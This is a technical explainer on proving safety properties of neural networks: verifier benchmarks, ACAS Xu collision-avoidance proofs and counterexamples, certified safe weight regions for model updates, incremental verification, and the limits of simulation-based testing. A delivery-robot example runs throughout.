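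This result concerns the worst case and doesn't set a maximum size for networks that can be verified. Katz and colleagues' tool, also named Reluplex, splits on a ReLU only after repeated attempts to settle it by other means. Splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often settled all the others. Verification time also depends heavily on the size of the input set. In one test, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that a network's output would stay the same if each input changed by up to 0.01, and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

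### What current tools can attempt

Ladner and colleagues describe benchmark problems with networks of very different sizes, including these:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight controller for a simulated drone | 275 | 6 | Does the drone remain stable? |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Is the advice appropriate? |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Does a tiny change to the pixels alter the label? |
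| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Same |
| Generators of road images | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | Does the image show a vehicle at the requested distance? |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Does changing some or all pixels slightly alter the label? |

Verification tools often run out of time on the problems set for them. In a separate trial, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions about image classifiers and failed to answer 2,994 of them. It left 14% of the questions about one classifier unanswered, even though researchers had trained all of these networks with provable robustness in mind.

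The parameter counts can also give too favorable an impression. The road-image generators are large but have only five inputs, so a verifier has few input ranges to split, and some of the VGG-16 questions involve changing only one pixel. Transformers, the design behind language models, appear only in small versions. The two in the table have two or three layers, label about 60% of images correctly, and are checked against changes of at most 1/255 of the brightness range. One benchmark does concern language, but the network it verifies has only about 4,000 parameters and receives 30 numbers that a separate, unverified language model has computed from a sentence.

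Proving properties of Cursor's coding model is far beyond current methods. These methods can comfortably verify a robot policy that receives a few distances and speeds, but the camera network that estimates those values is much harder to verify.

### From one decision to a whole crossing

Suppose the company proves that its policy always waits when a car is less than three seconds away, but the robot needs four seconds to clear the car's lane. If the robot sets off when a car is three and a half seconds away, the car can hit it even though the policy obeyed the rule. The three-second rule is an *open-loop* property, meaning that it concerns a single decision. Ruling out collisions requires *closed-loop* verification, which combines the network with a model of how everything moves and follows both through time.

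Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, calculate every situation that can arise when a network advises one aircraft how to avoid another. They divide the possible situations into small cells and use a verifier to list all the advice the network could give anywhere in each cell. They then use a model of flight to work out where the aircraft could be one second after each piece of advice, mark every cell that this region touches, and repeat the calculation from the marked cells. The proof fails if a marked cell includes a collision. If the marked cells stop changing and include no collision, the system is safe for all later time, because another second would only lead to the same cells.

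Each step adds some error. For example, a car might approach the robot's path at exactly 8.5 meters per second, with cells one meter wide. If the car starts 30 to 31 meters away, it will be 21.5 to 22.5 meters away after one second. This range touches two cells, so the calculation continues with 21 to 23 meters. The calculated range widens to 12 to 15 meters after two seconds and 3 to 7 meters after three, when the real car would be 4.5 to 5.5 meters away. If the company required a gap of at least 4 meters at that moment, the proof would fail although the situation was safe.

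Smaller cells reduce the error, but halving their width in three dimensions produces eight times as many. Julian and Kochenderfer already needed 74.1 million cells and 227 hours of processor time for one of their two systems.

### The aircraft table and its neural copy

Aircraft collision avoidance has become the standard test for these methods. The US Federal Aviation Administration began developing ACAS X to succeed the system that large airliners have to carry. Its designers built a probabilistic model of how two aircraft might climb, descend or turn during an encounter. They then had a computer search for the advice that would best prevent collisions without too many needless alerts, instead of writing the rules by hand. The search produced a huge table of scores.

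Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, checked the table for airliners, which contains advice for pilots to climb, descend or avoid doing so. For each piece of advice, they derived formulas for the positions and speeds from which a pilot who followed it could not collide, and proved the formulas correct with a theorem prover. They then compared the formulas with the table at all 648.6 billion of its grid points. For a pilot who reacts after three seconds, they found counterexamples at 2.3% of the points, where the table's advice was not provably safe but other advice would have been. At the rest, either the table's advice was safe or no other advice would have been.

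In one counterexample, an aircraft climbs through the altitude of another that is descending toward it. The table's advice is to stop climbing, and following it leads to a near collision about 20 seconds later. The main cause was a poor estimate of horizontal timing, which the developers then worked to improve. Not every counterexample was a real fault, because the analysis assumed that pilots follow the first advice forever, whereas ACAS X would often have corrected that advice.

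ACAS Xu, the version for drones, advises turns. Its table took up more than 2 gigabytes, a problem for certified aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate it, which together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes as inputs the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. It scores five options: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict" (no turn needed). The system chooses which network to use based on the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation.

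### Proved properties, and collisions anyway

Katz and colleagues tested ten open-loop properties of these networks:

| Situation | Required output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder straight ahead, flying toward the drone or away from it (two properties) | Not "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
| Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" within a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks; 4 timed out |
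| Same | "Clear of conflict" never the worst option | Proved for 1 network; counterexamples in 35 |
| Intruder close, approaching from the left | Strong right turn | Proved for the one network tested |
| Intruder nearby, previous advice "weak right" | Strong left turn | Proved for the one network tested |
| Intruder far away (two properties) | "Clear of conflict" | Proved for one network each |
| Large vertical separation | No strong turn | Timed out |
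| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Counterexample |

The researchers accepted the 35 counterexamples because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. The last one was a real disagreement with the original table, and the researchers planned to correct it by retraining. Some of these calculations took days, whereas the 2026 competition allows 116 seconds for each.

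The proofs are correct, but they establish less than one might hope. For example, the property about an intruder flying straight at the drone covers distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with both aircraft flying at 960 feet per second or more. If they were at the same altitude, they would meet in less than a second, too soon for any turn to help. The property also doesn't specify which way to turn.

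Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, asked the closed-loop question about the same 45 networks. They started from every possible near collision, defined as less than 500 feet of horizontal distance with no vertical separation, and calculated backward, one second at a time, to see whether the aircraft could have started out of range. They rounded each situation to a grid before giving it to the network, so they only had to run the network on a finite number of inputs.

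They usually found a collision in less than a minute. When they replayed these cases on the original networks, without rounding, the aircraft still collided. In one case, the drone was moving out of the path of a faster aircraft behind it when the network turned it back into the path.

Random simulation would probably have missed some of these failures. Engineers had originally tested the networks in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of that size under their own assumptions. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average. With the vertical gap closing, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none. Every simulated collision with a closing gap involved a drone flying slower than 344 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 964.

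Bak and Tran obtained a proof for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. It required 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. However, it covers the networks with rounding added, so an operator who wanted the guarantee would have to fly that version.

### The flight these proofs assume

All of these results depend on a model of flight. Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and a drone that keeps its own speed and carries out every turn instantly and exactly. They also checked for collisions only once a second. These assumptions mostly favor the network, so the collisions are stronger evidence against it, since they can't be blamed on weather or a slow pilot. The same assumptions weaken the proof at high speed. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer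 similarly criticize earlier analyses for severely restricting how the intruder could maneuver.

Julian and Kochenderfer measured how far they could relax such assumptions before a proof failed. They trained their own simplified networks, inspired by ACAS X. For the network that advises climbing or descending, they assumed that the intruder flies level. The proof held when the pilot's acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared, but failed at 6. It also failed when the pilot took three seconds to respond, because the network kept reversing its advice while the pilot was still following earlier instructions. Adding a rule against repeated reversals made the proof work again.

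Their results for the network that handles turns were weaker. They proved it safe for one pair of speeds, with the intruder slightly slower than the aircraft avoiding it. The proof failed when they allowed position errors of 5%, and also when both aircraft flew at the same speed. Accumulated error was partly responsible for the second failure, but no calculation could have solved the underlying problem, because an intruder that maneuvers at least as well as its target can chase it into a collision.

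In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) start from a proof, in a logic designed for moving systems, that any controller is safe forever if it stays within certain limits. For a car following another, the limits might allow any acceleration that still leaves room to brake. They then verify that the network's output stays within the limits for every relevant input. This check covers single decisions and doesn't step through time, so no error builds up from one second to the next. On a benchmark for vertical collision avoidance, they proved safety for unlimited time in some scenarios and mapped the unsafe situations in others. The guarantee still depends on the equations of motion being right.

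### What a proof would establish about the robot

The delivery company could try to prove that if a car's distance and speed are within stated ranges, and the car accelerates by no more than 2 meters per second squared, June's policy never puts the robot in front of it. Such a proof would cover combinations of distance and speed that no log contains.

The theorem would also need an assumption about the camera. In *Compositional Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and Gopinath (2024) replace the camera network in the proof with a simpler description of its possible behavior, either worst-case or probabilistic. They then derive the condition that the real network must satisfy for the whole system to be safe, and check the network's outputs against it during use. For the robot, the condition might be that every estimated distance is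 correct to within two meters, which would be violated if the camera missed a car altogether.

With such a theorem, the robot could collide with a car only in crossings where some assumption fails. The company could show that it meets its limit of one collision in 10 million crossings by showing that the assumptions fail no more often than that. A month's log is again far too short. Even if every assumption held in all 20,000 crossings, the company could conclude only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 6,700, at 95% confidence.

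Changing even one weight would void the proof, as the small network from earlier shows. Suppose an update multiplies $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ by 1.01. The output at $x=-1$ is then 1.01, which violates the property $y \le 1$. If the factor is 0.99 instead, the property still holds, but the old proof doesn't show it because every bound in that proof was calculated with the old weight. In a deep network, changing one weight in an early layer can alter the bounds in every later layer.

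The company could rerun the verifier every month, which is practical if the network is small and the calculation takes half an hour. It could also prove the property for a range of weights, so that an update within that range would not need a new proof.

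## Proofs that still hold after an update

Developers can fix a network's input and bound its output over a whole set of weights, rather than fixing the weights and bounding the output over a set of inputs. If every choice of weights in the set satisfies a property, the set is a *safe region*, and any update that stays inside it preserves the property. Developers prove this once, before knowing the update, and then constrain training to stay inside the region.

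### A policy with two weights

Suppose the delivery robot's policy represents each situation as two numbers, called features, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results. The robot waits if this sum, called the *margin*, is positive and crosses if it is negative. June's weights are (3, −1). In one critical situation, where crossing would be dangerous, the features are (1, 2). The margin is 3 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 1, so the robot waits.

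Now let each weight move by up to $\alpha$ in either direction. The margin is smallest when both weights are as low as possible:

$$(3-\alpha)\times 1 + (-1-\alpha)\times 2 = 1-3\alpha$$

The robot therefore keeps waiting whenever $\alpha$ is below 1/3. If the company chooses $\alpha = 0.3$, the first weight can lie from 2.7 to 3.3 and the second from −1.3 to −0.7, and the margin is at least 0.1.

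Suppose training on July's logs produces the weights (2.4, −1.25). The margin would be 2.4 − 2.5 = −0.1, and the robot would cross. The company *clips* the update, moving any weight outside its range to the nearest end of that range. The first weight becomes 2.7 and the second stays at −1.25. The margin is now 0.2, so the robot waits, and nobody had to inspect July's logs or rerun a verifier.

Clipping also blocks some harmless updates. The weights (4, −1.4) would give a margin of 1.2, which is safer than June's, but they lie outside the box. Giving the two weights separate ranges, $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, can allow a larger box. The robot still waits if $\alpha_1 + 2\alpha_2$ is below 1. Equal ranges of almost 1/3 give a box with an area of about 0.44, while ranges of almost 1/2 and 1/4 give about 0.5, the largest possible.

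The proof so far covers a single situation. If each feature could also differ by 0.1, the smallest margin would be $0.6 - 3\alpha$, and $\alpha$ would have to stay below 0.2 instead of 1/3. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) proposed an early version of this combination, in which a verifier treats the network's weights as intervals. Wider intervals cover larger updates but loosen the bounds, and the proof fails once they are too wide.

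### Finding the largest box

A deep network has no one-line formula for its worst margin. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, developed a general method for finding safe regions, which they call *locally invariant domains*. Such a domain is a region $T$, all in one piece, that contains the current parameters $\theta$ and satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\theta',x,y)\big] \le \delta \quad \text{for every } \theta' \in T$$

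Here $\phi$ measures how badly the model does on an input $x$ whose correct answer is $y$, and $\delta$ is the highest average $\phi$ that the developer will accept. In the experiments, $\phi$ is one minus the accuracy.

The current parameters alone form such a region, but it allows no updates, so the researchers look for the largest one. Searching through every possible shape is hopeless. They use boxes, with a separate range for each parameter, and solve

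$$\max_{\alpha}\; |T(\alpha)| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bar\phi\big(T(\alpha),x_i,y_i\big)\le\delta$$

where $|T(\alpha)|$ is the size of the box, and $\bar\phi$ is an upper limit on $\phi$ that holds everywhere in it. They calculate $\bar\phi$ with interval bounds, using intervals for the weights as well as for the numbers passing between layers. This takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network normally.

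The search alternates between two steps. The first changes the ranges to maximize the size of the box minus a penalty for exceeding $\delta$. The second adjusts the strength of that penalty, raising it when the box breaks the limit. Accuracy is hard to optimize directly because it changes in jumps, so the search uses the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. A final check then calculates a lower limit on the actual accuracy throughout the finished box. The certificate is therefore valid even if the search goes badly and produces a poor box.

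A smaller box is often more useful than the largest one. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that the search tends to widen the ranges of weights that hardly affect the output, while leaving almost no room to change the weights that the next task needs. The best boxes for learning a second task appeared early in the search, so the researchers save boxes along the way and select among them during later training.

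During training, they *project* each proposed update onto the region, replacing it with the nearest point inside. For a box, this is the same clipping as in the robot example. The guarantee holds for any training algorithm and any new data, including data someone has tampered with. This matters to a company that trains on logs too large for anyone to read.

### From a sample to a guarantee

The definition concerns an average over every situation the model might meet, but the calculation uses only $N$ examples. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues correct for this by demanding a better result on the sample. If $\phi$ lies between 0 and 1, the sample average has to satisfy

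$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bar\phi\big(T(\alpha),x_i,y_i\big) \le \delta-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

for a confidence of $1-\beta$. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the correction is 3.9 percentage points. To guarantee an error rate of at most 10%, the developer needs a worst-case error of at most 6.1% on the sample.

This correction is far too large for rare harms. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the correction alone would be at least as large as the limit itself unless the sample contained about 1.5 million examples, or more than six years of the robot company's crossings. Sharper formulas for rare events need fewer examples. All these formulas assume that the examples are a random sample from the situations the model will face, so the company couldn't fill the sample with difficult crossings and still claim the same guarantee for ordinary ones.

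### How much room is left to learn

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested their method on handwritten digits, which a small network learned two at a time. In the hardest version, the network had to distinguish all the digits it had seen so far without being told which pair each came from. With an ordinary box, average accuracy on the second pair was only 20%, so the box preserved what the network had already learned largely by preventing it from learning new digits.

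The researchers got much better results when they used a small sample of the next task's data to estimate which weights that task would need. They froze the other 82.5% and searched for a box that gave the unfrozen weights room to change. Accuracy on the second pair rose to 73%, though results varied widely between runs. When they froze 95% of the weights, accuracy fell to 7% or less. Without data from the next task, the best version reached 39%.

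The robot company could look ahead in the same way, because it has July's logs before it retrains June's policy. Using them to shape the box wouldn't weaken the guarantee, since the final check depends only on June's property. The extra computation is modest. On two digit tasks, the whole procedure took 43 seconds, compared with 16 for ordinary training and 70 for InterContiNet, an earlier method that starts with a large box and shrinks it.

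Larger networks are harder to certify because the bounds loosen with every layer. Uncertainty in the early layers contributes the most, so those layers can end up almost frozen. In their tests with language models, the researchers avoided this by updating only a single layer added on top of each model. They first trained that layer to detect hate speech in one collection of texts, then updated it on five others. They could certify useful accuracy on the original texts, though accuracy on the new ones was sometimes slightly lower as a result. The certificate applies only while the underlying language model stays the same.

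Repeated updates can also leave less room for later ones. After each task, the developer calculates a new box and keeps only its overlap with the old one, so each added property can narrow a weight's allowed range but never widen it. If June's box allows the robot's first weight to lie between 2.7 and 3.3, and a property added in July requires it to lie between 2.6 and 2.9, the weight must stay between 2.7 and 2.9 from then on.

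*Effect of Spherical Parameter Space on Number of Non-Forgetting Tasks and Capacity* (2026) examines when such regions overlap. It uses an idealized model in which the best parameters for each task lie at random points on a high-dimensional sphere. The tasks' low-loss regions almost certainly share a point if the number of tasks is below $1/\cos^2\rho$, where the angle $\rho$ grows with the width of the regions. This allows three tasks at 60 degrees and 33 at 80 degrees. More tasks might fit, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. But a certified box is usually smaller than the true low-loss region, so a developer could fit fewer tasks than this result suggests.

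If the developer has kept data from the old tasks, it can compute a new box around the current parameters. How much this helps depends on where the last update ended. At the clipped July weights, (2.7, −1.25), the robot's margin is only 0.2, so the new $\alpha$ would have to be below 0.067. If training had ended at the opposite corner of the box, (3.3, −0.7), the margin would be 1.9 and $\alpha$ could be almost 0.63.

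### SafeAdapt

A guarantee of average accuracy isn't enough for a robot, because a robot that is right 99% of the time could still drive in front of a car at one junction. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) uses the same search for boxes but requires a safe action in every critical situation.

An engineer supplies a rule that labels an action unsafe in a situation if it has any chance of leading to harm in the next step. A program applies the rule to every situation and lists the critical ones, where at least one action is unsafe, along with the safe actions in each. The policy satisfies the property if its most probable action is safe in every situation on the list.

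That is a yes-or-no question, which gives the search nothing to optimize gradually. The researchers replace it with the total probability of the safe actions and require this to exceed a threshold. If a situation has $M$ safe actions, the threshold is

$$\frac{M}{1+M}$$

When the combined probability of the safe actions exceeds $M/(1+M)$, at least one of them has a probability above $1/(1+M)$. The unsafe actions together have less than $1/(1+M)$, so the most probable action is safe. To use one threshold for the whole list, the method sets $M$ to the largest number of safe actions in any situation on it. For the robot, "wait" is the only safe action in a critical situation, so its probability has to exceed 1/2.

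Maximizing the total probability of safe actions without a threshold could make a policy less safe. Suppose two safe actions have probabilities of 45% and 15%, and an unsafe one has 40%. The policy chooses the most probable action, which is safe. If the probabilities change to 38%, 23% and 39%, the safe total rises from 60% to 61%, but the policy now chooses the unsafe action. Both totals are below the threshold of 2/3, so the method would certify neither policy.

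The next step is to find the largest box in which the safe total provably exceeds the threshold in every listed situation. Training on the new task then proceeds as usual, except that after every gradient step (a small adjustment to the weights), the program clips the weights to keep them inside the box. Every policy produced during training, including the final one, is therefore safe on the old task.

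The proof rests on four assumptions:

- There are finitely many situations and actions.
- Every critical situation has at least one safe action.
- The policy already meets the threshold before the update.
- In use, the system always takes its most probable action.

The last assumption excludes policies that choose actions at random according to their probabilities. A standard formula for turning margins into probabilities gives "wait" a probability of 55% under the clipped July policy in the critical situation. The robot waits if it always takes the more probable action, but it would cross in front of the car 45% of the time if it chose at random according to these probabilities.

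### Results on a frozen lake

Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt in small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, an agent has to reach a goal without falling into holes in the ice. It first learned one layout and then another with the holes in different places. The researchers compared SafeAdapt with plain fine-tuning, which simply continues training on the new layout, and with *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), which penalizes changes to weights that mattered for the old task. These are the averages over ten training runs on a four-by-four grid:

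| Method | Critical situations handled safely, old layout | Safe trajectories, old layout | Goal reached, old layout | Goal reached, new layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 88% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| EWC | 94% | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

After plain fine-tuning, the agent still acted safely in 88% of the critical situations, but only 10% of its trajectories were safe, because a single bad choice can put the agent in a hole.

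EWC did better but sets no hard limit on how far a weight can move. Its penalty grows with the square of the change in a weight, so a large enough reward can outweigh it. Suppose the penalty on the robot's first weight is five times the square of the change. If each unit of decrease in the weight earns a reward of 2, training lowers it by 0.2 and the robot still waits in the critical situation. If the reward is 12, training lowers the weight by 1.2 and the robot crosses. A box would have limited the decrease to 0.3 in both cases. Anisimov and colleagues report results for only one EWC penalty strength. A stronger penalty might have kept more trajectories safe, but it would not have provided a proof.

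On an eight-by-eight grid, SafeAdapt remained fully safe on the old layout but reached the new goal only 88% of the time, while the other two methods always reached it. The evidence for SafeAdapt is weaker in the second environment, Poisoned Apple. Plain fine-tuning and EWC both left unsafe choices in about 7% of the critical situations, but the agents never encountered those situations on the old layout, so all their trajectories there were safe. SafeAdapt's agent still avoided poisoned apples on the old layout, but it became worse at collecting good ones, and its reward fell from 1.96 to 0.91.

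### What the certificate leaves out

The guarantee covers only the hazards of the old task. In Frozen Lake, the certificate applies only to the first layout. The agent avoided the new holes because training rewarded it for reaching the goal, but nobody had proved that it would avoid them.

Suppose the delivery robots start meeting electric scooters in August. If no engineer listed situations with scooters, the certificate doesn't cover them. The company can add those situations to the list, but it can't draw a new box until it has a policy that handles them safely. If that policy lies inside the old box, the old guarantee still holds. Otherwise, the company has to prove the old properties again for the new policy.

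The labels can also go out of date. If drivers start approaching a junction faster, an action that was safe in June may be unsafe in July, but the policy could still choose it because it would still be on the approved list.

Labels based only on the next step work as long as the robot always has a safe action left. A robot halfway across a road, with cars approaching from both sides, may not have one. The engineers would then have to label the decision to start crossing as unsafe, which requires a model of how the cars move. Anisimov and colleagues suggest taking such labels from a *shield*, a separate component that blocks unsafe actions during use.

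Listing every critical situation is realistic only for very simple inputs, not for camera images. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues can handle images by using a sample, but they guarantee only an average. A proof could cover ranges of inputs instead, but this leaves less room for updates, as when the robot's $\alpha$ fell from 1/3 to 0.2.

Even a correct box may contain no policy that does the new job. Suppose the company finds that the robot waits needlessly in a situation with features (2, 1), where June's margin is 5. The lowest margin in the box with $\alpha = 0.3$ is 4.1, so no permitted update will make the robot cross there. The weights (−1, 1) would make it cross in that situation and still wait in the critical one, but they are far outside the box.

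### Reusing the old proof

In *incremental verification*, the developer instead trains the new version freely and then checks it, reusing work from the previous proof to save time. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) built a tool for this called IVAN, described in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*. IVAN builds on branch and bound, a method that proves a property piece by piece.

IVAN saves the old proof's splits as a tree, with the original problem at the root and the solved pieces at the ends of the branches. In one example, proving a property of the updated network from scratch took nine bound calculations, four for problems that the verifier then had to split and five for the final pieces. Starting from the five pieces saved the other four calculations. IVAN also removed a split that had hardly improved the bounds in the old proof, which left three pieces to check. If the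 old splits aren't enough for the new network, IVAN adds more, so it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample.

Ugare and colleagues also proved how far the last layer can change before the old splits might stop working. Roughly, the total change must be less than the old proof's spare margin divided by the largest possible size of the numbers entering that layer. For the two-weight robot, this limit is $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45. It defines another safe region around June's weights, a circle instead of a box.

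On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as starting over for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. The updates in these tests stored the weights with less precision, which changes a network only slightly. The researchers also changed every weight at random. With changes of 2%, IVAN was still faster on all five networks they tried, but with changes of 10% it was slower on four of them because the old splits no longer suited the new network.

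Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, improved on this by using the old proof to decide where to look first. Their tool, Olive, starts with the pieces most likely to contain a counterexample, since one counterexample is enough to disprove the property. They tested it on 1,445 problems from 15 altered networks. On one network with 12% of its weights removed, Olive was about 35 times as fast as ordinary branch and bound, compared with 2.3 times for IVAN. Olive's advantage comes mainly from properties that turn out to be false. When a property holds, every piece must be checked regardless of order, and Olive performs about as well as IVAN.

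Neither group tested networks retrained on deployment logs. Ugare and colleagues argue that even their 2% random changes were larger overall than those from typical fine-tuning, which suggests that IVAN could help with small monthly updates.

Developers can also reuse verification work when the network stays the same. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a tool that records which combinations of choices it has ruled out and applies that record to new questions about the same network. The robot company could use such a tool if its engineers kept adding properties to check for June's policy.

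Clipping suits systems that update too often for a separate check. It would also help a fleet whose robots run different versions at once, because one box covers every version inside it. However, nobody has shown how to compute a useful box for a policy as large as those fleets use. Incremental verification suits larger, less frequent updates, and it can approve a good policy that a box would have excluded. The robot company could start by clipping July's update. If the clipped policy performed poorly, the company could train again without the box and give the verifier a few hours to check the result.

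## What simulated tests can establish about real use

A verifier could show that July's policy still obeys the rules its engineers wrote down, but not how often the robot will cause harm on real streets, where drivers break the law and the camera misses cars. To estimate that rate, the company has to count harms over many trials. Real trials are slow and can hurt people, so developers run most trials in a simulator. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) adds that a simulator resets faster and lets the tester choose the starting conditions.

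### Counting clean trials

Suppose the robot makes $n$ crossings, each with the same probability $p$ of harm, and that no crossing affects another. The probability that none of them ends in harm is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3. After $n$ clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is therefore about $3/n$, a result that statisticians call the *rule of three*.

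To show that hard braking happens at most once in 1,000 crossings, the company needs about 3,000 crossings without any. Its fleet makes that many in four or five days, but even a policy that forces hard braking once in 2,000 crossings, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing.

Showing that the fleet meets the collision limit of one in 10 million would take about 30 million crossings without a collision, which the fleet would need 125 years to log. A single collision in that time would raise the requirement to about 47 million crossings. The company's 10 million simulated crossings would also be too few. If none of them ended in a collision, the company could conclude only that the rate inside the simulator is below about 1 in 3.3 million.

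The rule also assumes that trials fail independently. If seven robots with the same policy reach the same badly marked roadworks on the same night, they provide little more evidence than one robot would.

### Making rare failures common in the simulator

Engineers can run fewer simulated trials by choosing which crossings to simulate. Suppose that in the simulator 1 driver in 100,000 fails to notice the robot, and 1 in 100 of those drivers hits it. The collision rate is then 1 in 10 million, and an engineer would need about a billion ordinary simulated crossings to see 100 collisions.

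With *importance sampling*, the engineer makes inattentive drivers much more common and corrects for this afterward. If half of the simulated drivers are inattentive, 1 crossing in 200 ends in a collision, so 20,000 crossings produce about 100. Inattentive drivers are now 50,000 times as common as before, so each collision counts as only 1/50,000 of one. The estimated rate is

$$\frac{100 \times \frac{1}{50{,}000}}{20{,}000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}$$

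This is about as precise as the estimate from a billion ordinary crossings.

*Adaptive stress testing*, which Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced in 2015 for the aircraft system ACAS X, searches for the most likely way a system can fail. A search program controls the disturbances in the simulator, such as a driver's acceleration or an error in the camera's distance estimate. It receives a reward for causing a collision and a penalty for each improbable disturbance, so it learns to find the more probable collisions. The method can find faults that random simulation would probably miss, like the aircraft collisions that rarely appeared in 1.5 million random encounters. But it doesn't estimate a harm rate, and finding no failure may only mean that the search was poor.

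Neither method corrects the simulator's own errors. If 1 real driver in 20,000 fails to notice the robot, the real collision rate is 1 in 2 million, five times the simulated rate. Importance sampling would still give 1 in 10 million, and more simulated crossings would only make the company more confident in the wrong number. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) criticizes importance sampling for driverless cars because developers struggle to model the real distribution of situations, which can bias the resulting guarantee.

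### How far the simulator is from the street

Robotics researchers often measure the gap by testing several policies both in simulation and on real robots. *SimFoundry* (2026) uses two common measures. The Pearson correlation measures how closely simulated and real scores fit a straight-line relationship, with 1 for a perfect fit. The other measure penalizes each pair of policies that the simulator ranks in the wrong order by the difference in their real performance.

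Some simulators now do very well on the first measure. *RoboWorld* (2026) describes a neural network that generates video of what a robot would see after each action. Across eight policies, its scores correlated at 0.989 with those from a real-world benchmark. The evaluation took 100 hours of computing on a high-end graphics processor.

Simulated success rates can correlate perfectly with real ones even when the simulator misses most of a policy's failures. If three policies succeed in 60%, 70% and 80% of real trials and in 75%, 85% and 95% of simulated ones, the correlation is 1 and the ranking is correct, but the simulator misses three quarters of the best policy's failures. The delivery company could use such a simulator to choose between two candidates for July's update, but not to tell a town council how often the robot forces drivers to brake.

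*World models*, which are simulators that learn from data how a scene changes after each action, often overestimate success. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that earlier world models showed robots completing grasps that had in fact failed. Based on a line fitted to their results, a true success rate of 20% would appear as about 27%. The paper's improved model reduced the average error from 12.9 percentage points to 7.1, although the "true" outcomes came from a conventional physics simulator, not real robots.

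Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness in *World Models Dream of Success*. They altered the actions in successful robot demonstrations, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the object too early. They ran the altered actions in a physics simulator to see which failed. A released world model scored 79% of 484 such failures as successes, and was no better than chance at telling failures from successes.

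The researchers then trained the model further on altered demonstrations, both failed and successful. The share of failures it scored as successes fell to 30%, but the share of successes it scored as failures rose to 38%. A model trained for equally long without the altered demonstrations scored 31% of successes as failures. The researchers warn against looking only at how many failures are scored as successes. On a set of longer tasks, the models scored 2.5% of failures as successes, but they also scored about 99% of successes as failures.

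A world model trained on the delivery company's logs could easily have the same fault, since almost every logged crossing ends well. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) argues that simulated evidence is also weaker when the evaluator isn't independent of the system it evaluates, as with Waymo's driver and simulator, or when the simulated conditions don't cover those of real use.

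### Bounding the gap

Researchers can also try to prove an upper limit on the gap instead of measuring its average. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) does this for the gap between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator. It constructs a function that gives, for every state and action, a limit on how far the model's prediction can be from the simulator's average prediction. The limit holds over the whole range of states with a stated probability. An engineer could then use the simple model to design a controller that tolerates errors of that size. The guarantee applies to the real system only as far as the detailed simulator matches reality.

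The calculation starts from sampled states, so it has to assume a limit on how quickly the error can change between them. That assumption is reasonable for a robot's wheels and motors, but much less so for drivers, who may stop for the robot at one distance and accelerate at a slightly shorter one.

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) shows how the gap affects the amount of real testing needed. The developer trains a policy to meet a stricter limit in the simulator, $\tilde\ell$, than the real limit $\ell$. Apart from a correction term, the real harm rate is then below the real limit by at least

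$$(\ell-\tilde\ell)-\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the gap. Suppose the delivery company allows 0.4 hard brakings per 1,000 simulated crossings and 1.0 per 1,000 real ones. If the gap is at most 0.1, the real rate is at most 0.5, and the company would need roughly 5,400 real crossings to confirm that it is below 1.0. If the gap could be 0.5, the real rate could be 0.9. Confirming that this is below 1.0 would take about 240,000 crossings, or a year of the fleet's work, and the company would have replaced the policy 12 times by then. With a gap of 0.7, the simulated result would guarantee nothing.

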